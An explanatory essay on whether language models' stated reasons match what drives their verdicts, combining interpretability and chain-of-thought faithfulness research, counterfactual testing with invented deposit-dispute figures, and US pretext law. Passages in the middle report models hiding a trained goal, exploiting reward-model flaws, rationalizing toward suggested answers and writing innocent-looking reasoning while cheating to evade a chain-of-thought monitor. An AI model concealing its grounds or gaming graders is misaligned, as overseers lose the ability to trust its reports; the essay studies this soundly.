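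The legal texts that models imitate may be flawed. In *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* (2026), Dan Simon, who developed the theory of coherence-based reasoning, argues that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. He argues that these violations grow naturally out of the mental processes that make complex decisions possible. Judicial opinions are ideal training material for AI, particularly in common-law systems, where past decisions are a source of law, so Simon thinks the violations may affect how machines reason about law. He asks whether we should prompt machines to imitate human judges or to remove the biases that judges leave in their opinions. He suggests that removing these biases could make machines more faithful to the law than judges are.

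The effect Simon describes is possible, but its size remains an empirical question. For example, a model that learns from opinions in which every point favours the winner may write just as one-sidedly about a close case. Removing the judges' biases would not necessarily make the model's stated reasons its operative ones. A model could learn to write impeccable legal reasoning and still reach its verdicts in a way that the reasoning doesn't mention.

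### Whether models can report on themselves

The addition example shows one failure of self-report in a small model that few people would now choose for serious work, but it does not show that models can never report what happens inside them. People have similar limits. Anthropic notes in its summary of the tracing research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

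Self-report is hard to test because a model can often give the right answer without any access to its own workings. It may have read about language models, or it may infer its reasons from what it has just written, as an outsider could. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues controlled for this by using two models. They trained the first to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character it would write. They then trained the second on examples of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. In one comparison, Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model in general, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly about 32 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as those involving longer answers.

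An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), comes closer to testing whether models can report what drove their decisions. They trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A model might learn to value natural light twice as much as quiet, for example, without ever reading a statement of that preference. Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to guess them. They could still report their weights with some accuracy, and further training on correct reports made them better at it, even for other kinds of decision. This suggests that developers could train a model to report its grounds more accurately, at least where they know what the grounds are, which they usually would not in a real deposit dispute.

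In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity for a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. It almost never claimed to detect anything in control trials, with nothing injected, so it was not simply agreeing with the question. The low success rate makes the model's reports about its internal states unreliable, but the successes are hard to explain as imitation.

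Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it had not. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own. The model seems to have drawn on its earlier internal state, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but it also made up a reason for a word it had not chosen.

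### Training for the answer and for appearances

Developers improve a model's reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, training reinforces any chain of thought that tends to precede a correct answer, whether or not that reasoning led to the answer.

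Grading a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts can teach it to hide its real grounds. Suppose a developer trains a model to decide deposit disputes and takes away points whenever its reasoning mentions a party's tone. The model might stop giving weight to rude letters, or it might keep giving weight to them without saying so, which earns the same score and may be easier to learn. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI found something similar. When the researchers made the score depend partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought, models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating at the task.

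Some developers keep a model's reasoning away from automated graders. OpenAI recommended this on 29 September 2026 in guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the aim is to stop models from evading the people and programs that monitor their reasoning. OpenAI wants to be able to read in the chain of thought that a model intends to cheat, and it would lose that evidence if training penalised the model for writing it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model that states such an intention more "monitorable" than one that leaves it out, and says the company measures monitorability during training and before release.

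Hiding a model's chain of thought from graders removes one reason for it to become misleading, but does not train the model to make it accurate. The chain of thought may still omit whatever the model computes without writing down. The policy also doesn't cover the statement of reasons that the model writes for the landlord and the tenant. That statement is part of the model's output, so graders can score it for how reasonable it sounds.

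Lindsey and colleagues examined an extreme case, a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to hide a goal. Its training text included invented reports about flaws in reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. Some supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and others to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws, including the one about chocolate, and penalised it for mentioning them, so it kept quiet about them when asked. The model also began adding verses about its own poems more often, although the training never directly taught it to. A feature for the invented flaws was active in all 100 short test conversations. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this and related features, the chance that the model would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48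 to 12 per cent. Because the researchers trained the concealment deliberately, the case doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it, but it confirms that training can make a model act on a consideration and deny doing so.

### Whether a chain of thought explains the answer

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would make a difference. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on some unstated factor. The reasoning must disclose every critical cause, though it need not record every internal computation. It must also be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

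The soundness requirement is odd. Barez and colleagues concede that a model may reason badly, in which case an accurate account of its reasoning would be unsound, but they still treat all four conditions as necessary. An adjudicator who follows a bad rule of thumb about inventories, and says so, has explained her verdict faithfully. Soundness matters to whether the verdict was justified, and the other three conditions are enough for the argument.

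Barez and colleagues cite several kinds of failure. Researchers have planted hints that change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. One might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct figure of 13 in the next step, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. Other models use shortcuts that their reasoning doesn't mention. Barez and colleagues include the addition example here, but it fits awkwardly because the model was describing its method after it had answered, not reasoning towards an answer.

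A closer example comes from the same tracing research. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do reliably without a calculator, and told it that a person had already got 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8. The trace indicated that it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5, and suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written calculation reached those instead. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation it described and kept to the right answer whatever the researchers suggested. The same model can therefore write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and rationalize on the next. (The trace did not reveal why it used the suggestion in the first place.)

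Barez and colleagues also show that many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. They collected 1,000 papers on the subject from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 217 of the papers, a central method or safety claim depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers in medicine and 3 of the 13 in law and finance, a sample too small to say much about law.

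The best reply is that reasoning text can be informative without being a complete record of causes. Barez and colleagues present several versions of this reply themselves, and they accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring. One version appeals to what Sun calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching similar cases but explain it from textbook medicine, and the doctor could still use the explanation to check the diagnosis. Wasserstrom defends judicial opinions in the same way, and his defence has the same limit. A lawyer can check that the missing inventory supports a ruling for the tenant, but if the model regularly rules against rude landlords, the lawyer won't discover this by reading its sound explanations one by one.

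A stronger version of the argument is that some chains of thought are part of the computation. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. If a deposit dispute depends on a long schedule of payments, deductions and interest, the written sums probably do determine the total. Even this inference is uncertain, because some models solve more problems when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Extra text can evidently help by giving the model more room to compute, whatever its content. The argument is also weakest for the verdicts that raise the most suspicion. Deciding whether to believe the tenant about a stain requires no long calculation, so a model could do it before writing anything.

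A model's stated reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that the landlord's rudeness counts against him, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong. If it doesn't mention his rudeness, that is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, and how much weaker depends partly on how easily models can keep things out of their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study that tested whether models could follow rules while they reasoned, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, and most were below 10 per cent. The same models followed such rules in their final answers between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time.

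These results suggest that deliberate concealment in the chain of thought is difficult, at least for the models in the study, and that a statement of reasons written for the parties is easier to shape than the reasoning before it. But a model can leave something out without controlling its reasoning. For example, it may never have written anything about the rude letter.

Barez and colleagues also consider whether they are asking too much of models, since people rationalize as well. They answer that we can check people's accounts in critical fields against documents and other direct evidence, that people don't normally go through training that separates their words from their thoughts, and that we can inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong or illegal with a person. The point about training is less convincing for judges, who learn to write opinions as deductions however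 they reached the result. The point about inspection is the strongest, but such inspection is still only partly possible. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current tools take a great deal of computing power, are hard even for experts to interpret and do not scale to the most advanced models.

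## How to test whether a stated reason was operative

A tester can learn a good deal about a decider's grounds by changing one consideration in a case, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. It suits language models well because a tester can give a model the same case hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

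### The procedure

In the deposit dispute, a model orders the landlord to return the deposit "because there was no inventory". The landlord suspects that the tenant's polite letter influenced the model more. He can test this in six steps.

1. Name the stated reason (the missing inventory) and the suspected unstated one (the tenant's polite tone).
2. For each, write a version of the file that changes nothing else. One version adds a signed inventory recording a clean carpet. The other makes the tenant's letter rude but keeps every fact in it.
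3. Write a placebo version, with an edit that ought to make no difference, such as a harmless rewording.
4. Put each version to the model many times, with the same instructions and settings.
5. Compare how often the tenant wins under each version.
6. Read the explanations and count how many cite each factor as a reason.

The placebo is necessary because trivial edits change verdicts too. When Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, reworded a human-rights question without changing its meaning, five models changed their verdicts in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of cases. Removing a stated reason has to change verdicts more often than rewording does before the change is evidence that the reason was operative.

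A placebo should also resemble the real edit in size and position. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models that had rejected an option, saying that its description lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and, for comparison, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one set of runs, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when added to the rejected option's description than when added to that of an option the model had never mentioned. A reworded sentence is therefore a fair placebo for a change of tone, but a new inventory would be better compared with an irrelevant document of the same length in the same place, such as the boiler manual.

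The last step needs care because a model can mention a factor without giving it as a reason. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) ignores explanations that merely repeat a detail from the file, but counts those that dismiss a factor, for instance by calling it irrelevant. This suits its purpose of finding influences that a reader of the reasoning would miss. Someone testing whether reasons are true should count dismissals separately, because a model that falsely denies being influenced by tone misleads the reader more than one that doesn't mention tone. A model can also cite a stand-in for the factor. If the rude letter makes the tenant seem less believable, the explanation may mention only her credibility.

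### The deposit dispute in numbers

The effect of a factor is the rate of a given verdict with the factor present, minus the rate with the factor changed:

effect = tenant's win rate with the factor − tenant's win rate with the factor changed

The table applies this to invented figures, with 200 runs of each version. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much a difference would typically vary by chance if the tester repeated all the runs. For two win rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the standard error of the difference is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

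| Version of the file | Tenant wins, of 200 | Win rate | Effect, in points | Effect beyond the placebo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 70% | | |
| Harmless rewording | 136 | 68% | 2 (4.6) | |
| Inventory supplied | 132 | 66% | 4 (4.7) | 2 (4.7) |
| Tenant writes rudely | 96 | 48% | 22 (4.8) | 20 (4.8) |

The last column is the factor's effect minus the placebo's. The original win rate cancels out, so this equals the win rate after the rewording minus the win rate after the real edit. For the inventory, the difference is 68 − 66 = 2 points, less than half a standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. For tone, it is 68 − 48 = 20 points, more than four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

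Suppose that nearly every explanation cites the missing inventory and none cites the tenant's tone. The model then appears to give a reason that made no difference and to omit one that did. Two measures can score this mismatch across many factors at once. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) calculates the correlation between the size of each factor's effect and how often explanations present it as an influence. *LIBERTy* (2026) proposes order-faithfulness, which checks only whether an explanation ranks the factors in the order of their true effects. On these figures, the model scores badly on both.

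The finding about tone is sound, though it doesn't settle whether tone ought to matter. The finding about the inventory is wrong.

### When either of two reasons would be enough

The landlord also had no photographs of the carpet from the start of the tenancy. The tester now supplies those, first alone and then together with the inventory. The next table shows how many times out of 200 the tenant won, again with invented figures.

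| | No photographs | Photographs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No inventory | 140 | 130 |
| Inventory supplied | 132 | 40 |

Supplying the photographs alone lowers the tenant's win rate by 5 points (standard error 4.7), similar to the 4 points for the inventory. Supplying both lowers it by 50 points (standard error 4.3), from 70 to 20 per cent, far more than the sum of the separate effects, which is about 9 points. The model seems to favour the landlord only when he has both documents, so the lack of either is usually enough for the tenant to win. The missing inventory was one of two sufficient reasons, and the first test failed to detect it because the photographs were still missing, which produced the same verdict.

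This is overdetermination, and it defeats any test that removes one reason at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at once, and either alone would have shattered it. If a cause has to be something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

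Lawyers call this the "but for" test. It is too strict as a definition of an operative reason, because it implies that neither gap in the landlord's evidence helped to produce the verdict, although filling both usually reverses it. Philosophers have largely come to the same view of causes in general. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory defining causation by what would otherwise have happened, held that passing the test is sufficient for causation but not necessary, as Mueller notes. According to Hitchcock (2007), many authors, though not Lewis, treat overdetermination as a counterexample to the idea that causes must pass the test.

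"But for" is still the right question for some purposes, such as finding out whether an inventory alone would have saved the landlord. It probably wouldn't have. But a looser definition works better for finding out whether the model relied on the missing inventory. We can call a consideration operative if it belongs to a group that would change the verdict if everything in it changed together, and no smaller part of the group would do so. The missing inventory qualifies because it forms such a group with the missing photographs. Without the condition about smaller parts, the colour of the landlord's front door would also count as operative, since changing the door, the inventory and the photographs together changes the verdict.

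A tester can also add a possible cause where it is absent, as Mueller recommends for research on a model's components. For example, the tester could start with a file in which the landlord has both documents and the tenant wins 40 times out of 200. If the tenant wins 130 times when only the inventory is removed, its absence alone has raised her win rate by 45 percentage points, compared with 4 in the original test.

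Neither method can show that both gaps actually contributed to the verdict. A model might rule for the tenant based only on the missing inventory, but rely on the missing photographs when an inventory is present. In the first case, the missing photographs would be a backup reason that played no part in the verdict, which philosophers call preemption. Yet the four numbers in the table could be the same as if both gaps had contributed. Preemption led Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory of causation fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, and Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories still fail on some cases.

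Joint removal also requires many more runs as the number of considerations grows. Ten considerations, each either present or changed, produce 1,024 versions of the file, and running each version 200 times takes more than 200,000 runs. As a compromise, Mueller suggests building up combinations step by step, though this search may miss some. In a legal dispute, knowledge of the subject helps a good deal in choosing which combinations to test. Anyone who has handled deposit claims would think of photographs as a substitute for an inventory and would test that pair early.

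Some researchers instead remove groups of considerations inside the model. A concept can appear in both a model's reasoning and its prediction without having driven the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore subtracts all the shared concepts from the model's internal activity at once and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall is evidence that the shared concepts supported the answer. Little or no fall may mean that the reasoning was a rationalization, but it doesn't prove this, since something outside the group could also have been sufficient for the answer.

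Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in extracts from American judgments, and the models seldom changed their answers. The researchers note that the models may have ignored the citation, or that the surrounding text may already have contained all the information the citation would have added.

### Edits that change too much or test the wrong thing

A counterfactual test assumes that the edit changes only the factor being tested, but edits often change too much or too little. Researchers usually have a second language model write the edits. Matton and colleagues list some of the failures in theirs. An edit meant to hide a patient's sex deleted the word "man" but left "he". Another, meant to swap the races of two people, also swapped their sexes. A third removed the result of an ultrasound scan but left in a question about the growth the scan had found. When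 Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check their edits for unintended changes, they discarded 42 per cent of the factors they had planned to test.

Similar mistakes are easy to make with the deposit file. If the tester adds an inventory but leaves in the tenant's complaint that there never was one, the model may react to the contradiction. A rude version of her letter might be shorter, or might make her denial about the stain harder to find among the insults. Some considerations can't be separated. "There was no inventory" and "the landlord has no signed record of the carpet's condition" describe nearly the same fact, so a tester can't change one without changing the other.

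Sometimes the correct verdict is the same before and after the change. An inventory that lists the furniture but omits the carpet doesn't help the landlord, so a model that still rules for the tenant is deciding correctly, whatever its grounds. Sadhu and colleagues faced this problem when they asked models whether the facts of a case violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights and then asked about a different article, because "no violation" can be the right answer to both questions. They therefore repeated the test on cases where the correct answers differed, so that a model following the law would have to change its verdict.

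The opposite mistake is to attribute a change in the verdict to the stated reason when the edit caused it in some other way. Adding an inventory that records a clean carpet fills a gap in the paperwork, but it also adds evidence that the tenant made the stain. That evidence could change a model's verdict even if the gap had played no part in it. One check is to leave the inventory missing and change the rules in the file so that landlords no longer need one. If both edits move the verdict by a similar amount, the case for the stated reason is much stronger.

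Researchers can record even the verdict incorrectly. Rastogi used a program to read the models' choices. In 17.1 per cent of the responses where this could be checked, the program recorded the option the model had just rejected. Uncorrected, these errors would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four.

### Too few runs

With 20 runs of each version instead of 200, the standard error for the tone effect would be about 15 points, and a tester would have no good reason to think a 22-point difference was real. Small samples are common because runs take time and money. Sadhu and colleagues used 30 cases per comparison. In one comparison, the model changed its verdict 31 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of about 14 to 48 per cent.

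In 200 runs, the inventory's effect beyond the placebo was 2 points, with a plausible range from about −7 to 11, so the test detected no effect but could not rule one out. Real effects can be that small. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a formal tone raised loan approvals by 3 or 4 points in two models, though the models' reasoning usually didn't cite it. At win rates like those in the deposit dispute, a tester would need roughly 2,100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

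Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 different applications for each factor and directly compared the two versions of each application. In that design, only the applications where the verdict changes carry information about the factor, so a large sample can contain little evidence. Testing many applications shows whether tone matters across loan applications in general, but the landlord wants to know about his own file, which is better tested by running that file many times. Matton and colleagues try to do both. They run each question 50 times and use a statistical model that assumes similar factors have effects of similar size across questions. This makes the estimates steadier but could hide an unusual case.

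Testing more factors produces more false positives. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one in twenty factors that had no effect on the verdict will look influential by chance. The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence for each factor as the number tested grows.

### Deciders who can answer only once

A judge can't decide the same case 200 times. If someone shows her the deposit file again with an inventory added, she will remember her ruling and may want to stand by it. Experimenters instead give different versions of the file to different judges at random and compare win rates as before, but this measures an average over the group. If a rude letter lowers the tenant's win rate by 20 points, it may have changed the ruling of one judge in five and made no difference to the rest. The average doesn't show whether the letter changed a particular judge's ruling.

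The same difficulty affects models in a milder form. In the invented figures, 44 of the tenant's 140 wins became losses when her letter was rude. A landlord who received one of those 140 verdicts can learn that the model tends to favour polite tenants in disputes like his, but not whether his own verdict was one of the 44.

### Predicting a verdict and explaining it

When no experiment is possible, a researcher could use past decisions. They could train a program on an adjudicator's old files until it predicted her rulings nine times out of ten, then check which facts its predictions depended on. If her stated reason was a missing inventory and the predictions depended heavily on that fact, this would seem to confirm her reason.

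A program's accurate predictions would only weakly confirm a judge's stated reason, because a program can predict well from facts that had no influence on her. Landlords who keep no inventories may also write rude letters, take no photographs and miss deadlines. If these habits go together, any one of them will predict the verdict, whether or not she responded to it. The program might even do well using only the name of the letting agent. It can predict accurately as long as new files resemble old ones, but explaining the verdict requires knowing what would have happened if the landlord had kept an inventory and changed nothing else.

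*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims about language models that researchers use to account for human choices. A model may predict what people choose, produce a plausible rationale for the choice, or explain why they made it, and each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. A system that does the first two can look as if it does the third. One test is to have the system explain a ruling for the tenant, then tell it that the landlord won. If it explains that verdict just as convincingly, the fluency of its explanations is not evidence of the adjudicator's reasons.

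Wang accepts that prediction is valuable and objects only to calling it explanation. Prediction may often be all that anyone needs. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a claim wants to know who will win, and an accurate program is more useful to her than an unreliable theory of the adjudicator's mind. The difference between prediction and explanation matters when she wants to change the outcome, for example by advising a landlord on what records to keep.

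Past decisions can support an explanation if the factor in question changed for reasons unrelated to the merits of each case. If a letting agency began making inventories for all its landlords on a fixed date, comparing the adjudicator's rulings before and after that date would come close to an experiment. Wang also recommends negative controls, which are comparisons where no effect should appear. If tenants of the same agency also began to win less often in disputes about unpaid rent, where inventories are irrelevant, something else had probably changed. Records of how the adjudicator worked can also help. If they show that she drafted her ruling before opening the folder that would have held the inventory, its absence is unlikely to have been her reason.

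## How courts test the reasons that others give

Judges regularly have to decide whether someone else's stated reason was the real one. An employer may say he rejected an applicant because of misconduct, or a prosecutor may say she removed a juror because the juror knew a witness. Courts can't rerun these decisions with one fact changed, as researchers can with a language model, so they look at how the same person treated similar cases, whether the facts behind the reason are true, and what the documents show. American courts have several set procedures for this, which differ in what they count as a real reason.

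### Pretext in employment

The best-known procedure comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, was laid off by an aircraft manufacturer in 1964. He believed the company's employment practices were racist, and in protest he and others stalled their cars on the roads to its plant during the morning rush hour. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing the stall-in and another protest at which someone had padlocked the door of an office building.

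Green sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in employment. The Court set out three steps for such cases.

1. The applicant makes a preliminary (or "prima facie") case. He shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for a job he was qualified to do, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
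2. The employer states a legitimate reason for the rejection. It has to offer evidence for the reason but does not yet have to persuade anyone.
3. The applicant tries to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, a cover for discrimination.

The first step rules out some common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. The second commits the employer to a reason that the applicant can then challenge.

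For the third step, the Court thought it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. This comparison holds the stated reason fixed and varies race. If the company had rehired white workers who blocked the road, the stall-in can't have been enough by itself to rule Green out. But the company might still have rehired him if he had never protested, in which case his race and the stall-in were both operative reasons, and the stated reason was true but incomplete. The Court allowed for this by letting Green win if the reason was either a pretext or "discriminatory in its application".

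In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a jury may conclude once it finds that an employer's stated reason is false. The company fired Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, after 40 years, and said that he had kept inaccurate attendance records. Most of the supposed errors were entries showing that workers had arrived at 7 a.m. for a 7 a.m. shift. Reeves explained that the time clock often failed, and that he then checked who was at their workstations and wrote in 7 a.m. The manager behind the dismissal admitted that the clock sometimes failed and that supervisors did this. According to Reeves, the same manager told him on the day he was fired that the reason was his failure to report one employee's absence on two days in September, but Reeves had spent those days in hospital.

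An appeal court accepted that a jury could disbelieve the company, but held that Reeves also needed separate evidence that his age was the motive. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a jury that rejects the stated reason may, but need not, infer discrimination from its falsity together with the preliminary case. The Court reasoned that lying about an important fact is evidence of guilt. It added that an employer is in the best position to say why it acted, so if its innocent explanation fails, discrimination may well be the most likely explanation left. The inference fails if the lie hid a different motive, as when a manager invents bad records because he wants to give the job to his nephew.

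Both arguments assume an employer who knows why he acted. A manager could be as sincere, and as wrong, about why he fired an older man as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were about their stockings. A jury that calls him a liar would then be mistaken about him but might still be right about the role of age. (Reeves had other evidence anyway. He testified that the manager had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower.)

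Two of the nine justices want to reconsider the three steps. Thomas (2025), joined by Justice Gorsuch, objects in his dissent in *Hittle v. City of Stockton* that the Court designed the steps for trials before a judge, but that lower courts now mostly use them to decide whether a claim should go to trial. At that stage, an employee needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in his favour. Hittle, a fire chief, lost without a trial because he had not shown that the city's reasons were pretexts, even though two of the most serious charges against him concerned attendance at a religious event.

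According to SCOTUSblog's *Hittle v. City of Stockton, California*, Hittle also asked in his petition whether an employee has to disprove the employer's reason, given that an action can have more than one "but for" cause. His question raises a good objection. If Green's protest and his race were both necessary for his rejection, the company's reason was true and he could never disprove it.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (June 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that held members of majority groups to a higher standard of evidence, but it kept the three-step *McDonnell Douglas* framework. On 5 October 2026, it refused two more requests to revisit the framework, according to the National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026), which still calls it the predominant method for judging discrimination claims before trial.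 Elletson (2026), in *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*, reports another refusal two weeks later. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that if the Court drops the framework and other judge-made additions to Title VII, judges will dispose of far fewer claims before trial, which would mostly help employees.

### Whether the decision would have been the same

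Sometimes a decision-maker admits to an improper reason. Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, had made an obscene gesture at two girls and told a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress. The school board did not renew his contract. When he asked why, the superintendent cited the gesture and the call to the radio station, though the First Amendment protected the call.

A trial court ordered the school board to rehire Doyle, a teacher, because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision not to keep him. In *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Doyle first had to show that the call was a substantial or motivating factor, but the board could then avoid liability by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, the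 Court argued, a teacher about to lose his job could protect himself by saying something controversial. The Court thought the Constitution was satisfied if speaking out left him no worse off than keeping quiet would have.

This counterfactual test puts the burden of proof on the decider. When a decision is overdetermined, the test can give a different result from asking which reasons influenced the board. If the gesture and the call were each sufficient, the call helped to produce the decision, yet Doyle loses. That is sensible if the aim is to compensate people for harm caused by an improper reason. It makes less sense if the aim is to stop officials from punishing speech, because a board that has another sufficient reason can punish speech without being held liable. In 1991 Congress adopted a compromise for Title VII. An employee who proves that race was a motivating factor has proved a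 violation, but an employer that would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and reinstatement, though it may still have to pay the employee's legal fees.

The test is weak in practice because nobody can observe the decision the board would have made. The board can point to how it treated other rude teachers, if there were any. Beyond that, the evidence is largely testimony from people with a strong incentive to say they would have made the same decision.

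### Jurors struck and jurors kept

In American criminal trials each side may remove a set number of prospective jurors by "peremptory strikes", traditionally without giving a reason. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) barred prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race and created a three-step procedure much like the one for employers. The defendant points to signs of discrimination, the prosecutor gives race-neutral reasons, and the judge decides whether those were the actual reasons. The third step matters most because almost any prosecutor can find a race-neutral reason to strike almost any juror.

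In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court tested prosecutors' stated reasons for rejecting jurors. Texas prosecutors had used peremptory strikes against 10 of the 11 black people still eligible for a jury. They said they struck one, Billy Jean Fields, for his views on rehabilitation, but they had accepted white jurors who said similar things. When the defence pointed out that they had misdescribed his views, they added that his brother had a criminal record. The Court held that if a stated reason applies just as well to a similar white juror whom the prosecutor kept, that is evidence of discrimination. It also refused to consider better reasons that a judge might think of later, because a prosecutor has to justify a strike with the reasons he gives.

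Justice Thomas argued in dissent that a white juror is comparable only if all the prosecutor's reasons apply to him. He had a point, since a white juror who shared Fields's views but had no convicted brother differs from him in more than race. Experimenters have the same problem with edits that change more than one thing. But under Thomas's rule, a prosecutor could defeat any comparison by listing enough reasons. Several imperfect comparisons can also be strong evidence when they all support the same conclusion.

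The same Mississippi prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers six times for murdering four people at a furniture store. Over the six trials, the state struck 41 of the 42 black prospective jurors it could have struck. At the second trial, the prosecutor justified one strike by saying the juror had been nodding off, and the trial judge found that this was false. At the sixth, the state struck five of the six black candidates, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) compared the state's questioning of those five with its questioning of the white jurors who served. The state had asked the five black candidates 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and the 11 white jurors 12 questions in all.

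Unequal questioning can produce true reasons for striking a candidate. A prosecutor who asks only black candidates about their friends and relatives will find awkward connections only among black candidates. The state said it struck Carolyn Wright partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at a Wal-Mart where Flowers's father also worked. Three white candidates also knew many people involved in the case, but the state did not question them individually about their links to witnesses. It also wrongly claimed that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters.

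The Court overturned the conviction because all these facts together showed that race had motivated the strike against Wright "in substantial part". It did not decide whether any one of them would have been enough, or ask, as it had in Doyle's case, whether the state would have struck her anyway.

In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court enforced the third step in another Mississippi case, *Pitchford v. Cain*. A federal trial court had found that no state court had completed the three steps and that the original judge had "thwarted" the defence's attempt to argue pretext, but the state's highest court had treated Pitchford as having given up the argument. According to Denning's *Case Summary*, the justices sided with Pitchford by five votes to four, holding that the state court had unreasonably found that he gave up the argument and had unreasonably applied *Batson*.

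### Agencies and contrived reasons

Government agencies must usually explain their decisions, and a court reviewing a decision may uphold it only on the grounds the agency gave. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, basing its refusal on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would not consider them because the commission itself had not relied on them.

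*Chenery* stops lawyers from inventing reasons in court, but it doesn't stop an agency from inventing them earlier. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result, and this time justified it by its own experience of reorganisations. The Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule doesn't require anyone to find out whether the commission had reconsidered with an open mind or had only written a better opinion for a conclusion it already held. A court also doesn't always have to send a flawed decision back. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavoured vaping products, the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider whether the agency's error had been harmless, so the same-decision question arises in this area too.

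Courts also generally bar lawyers from questioning officials about how they reached a decision, which makes it harder to find out what moved an agency. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he set the maximum charges of livestock dealers, including how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said that he should never have been questioned in this way, because a judge could not be, and officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. It later allowed such questioning where there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

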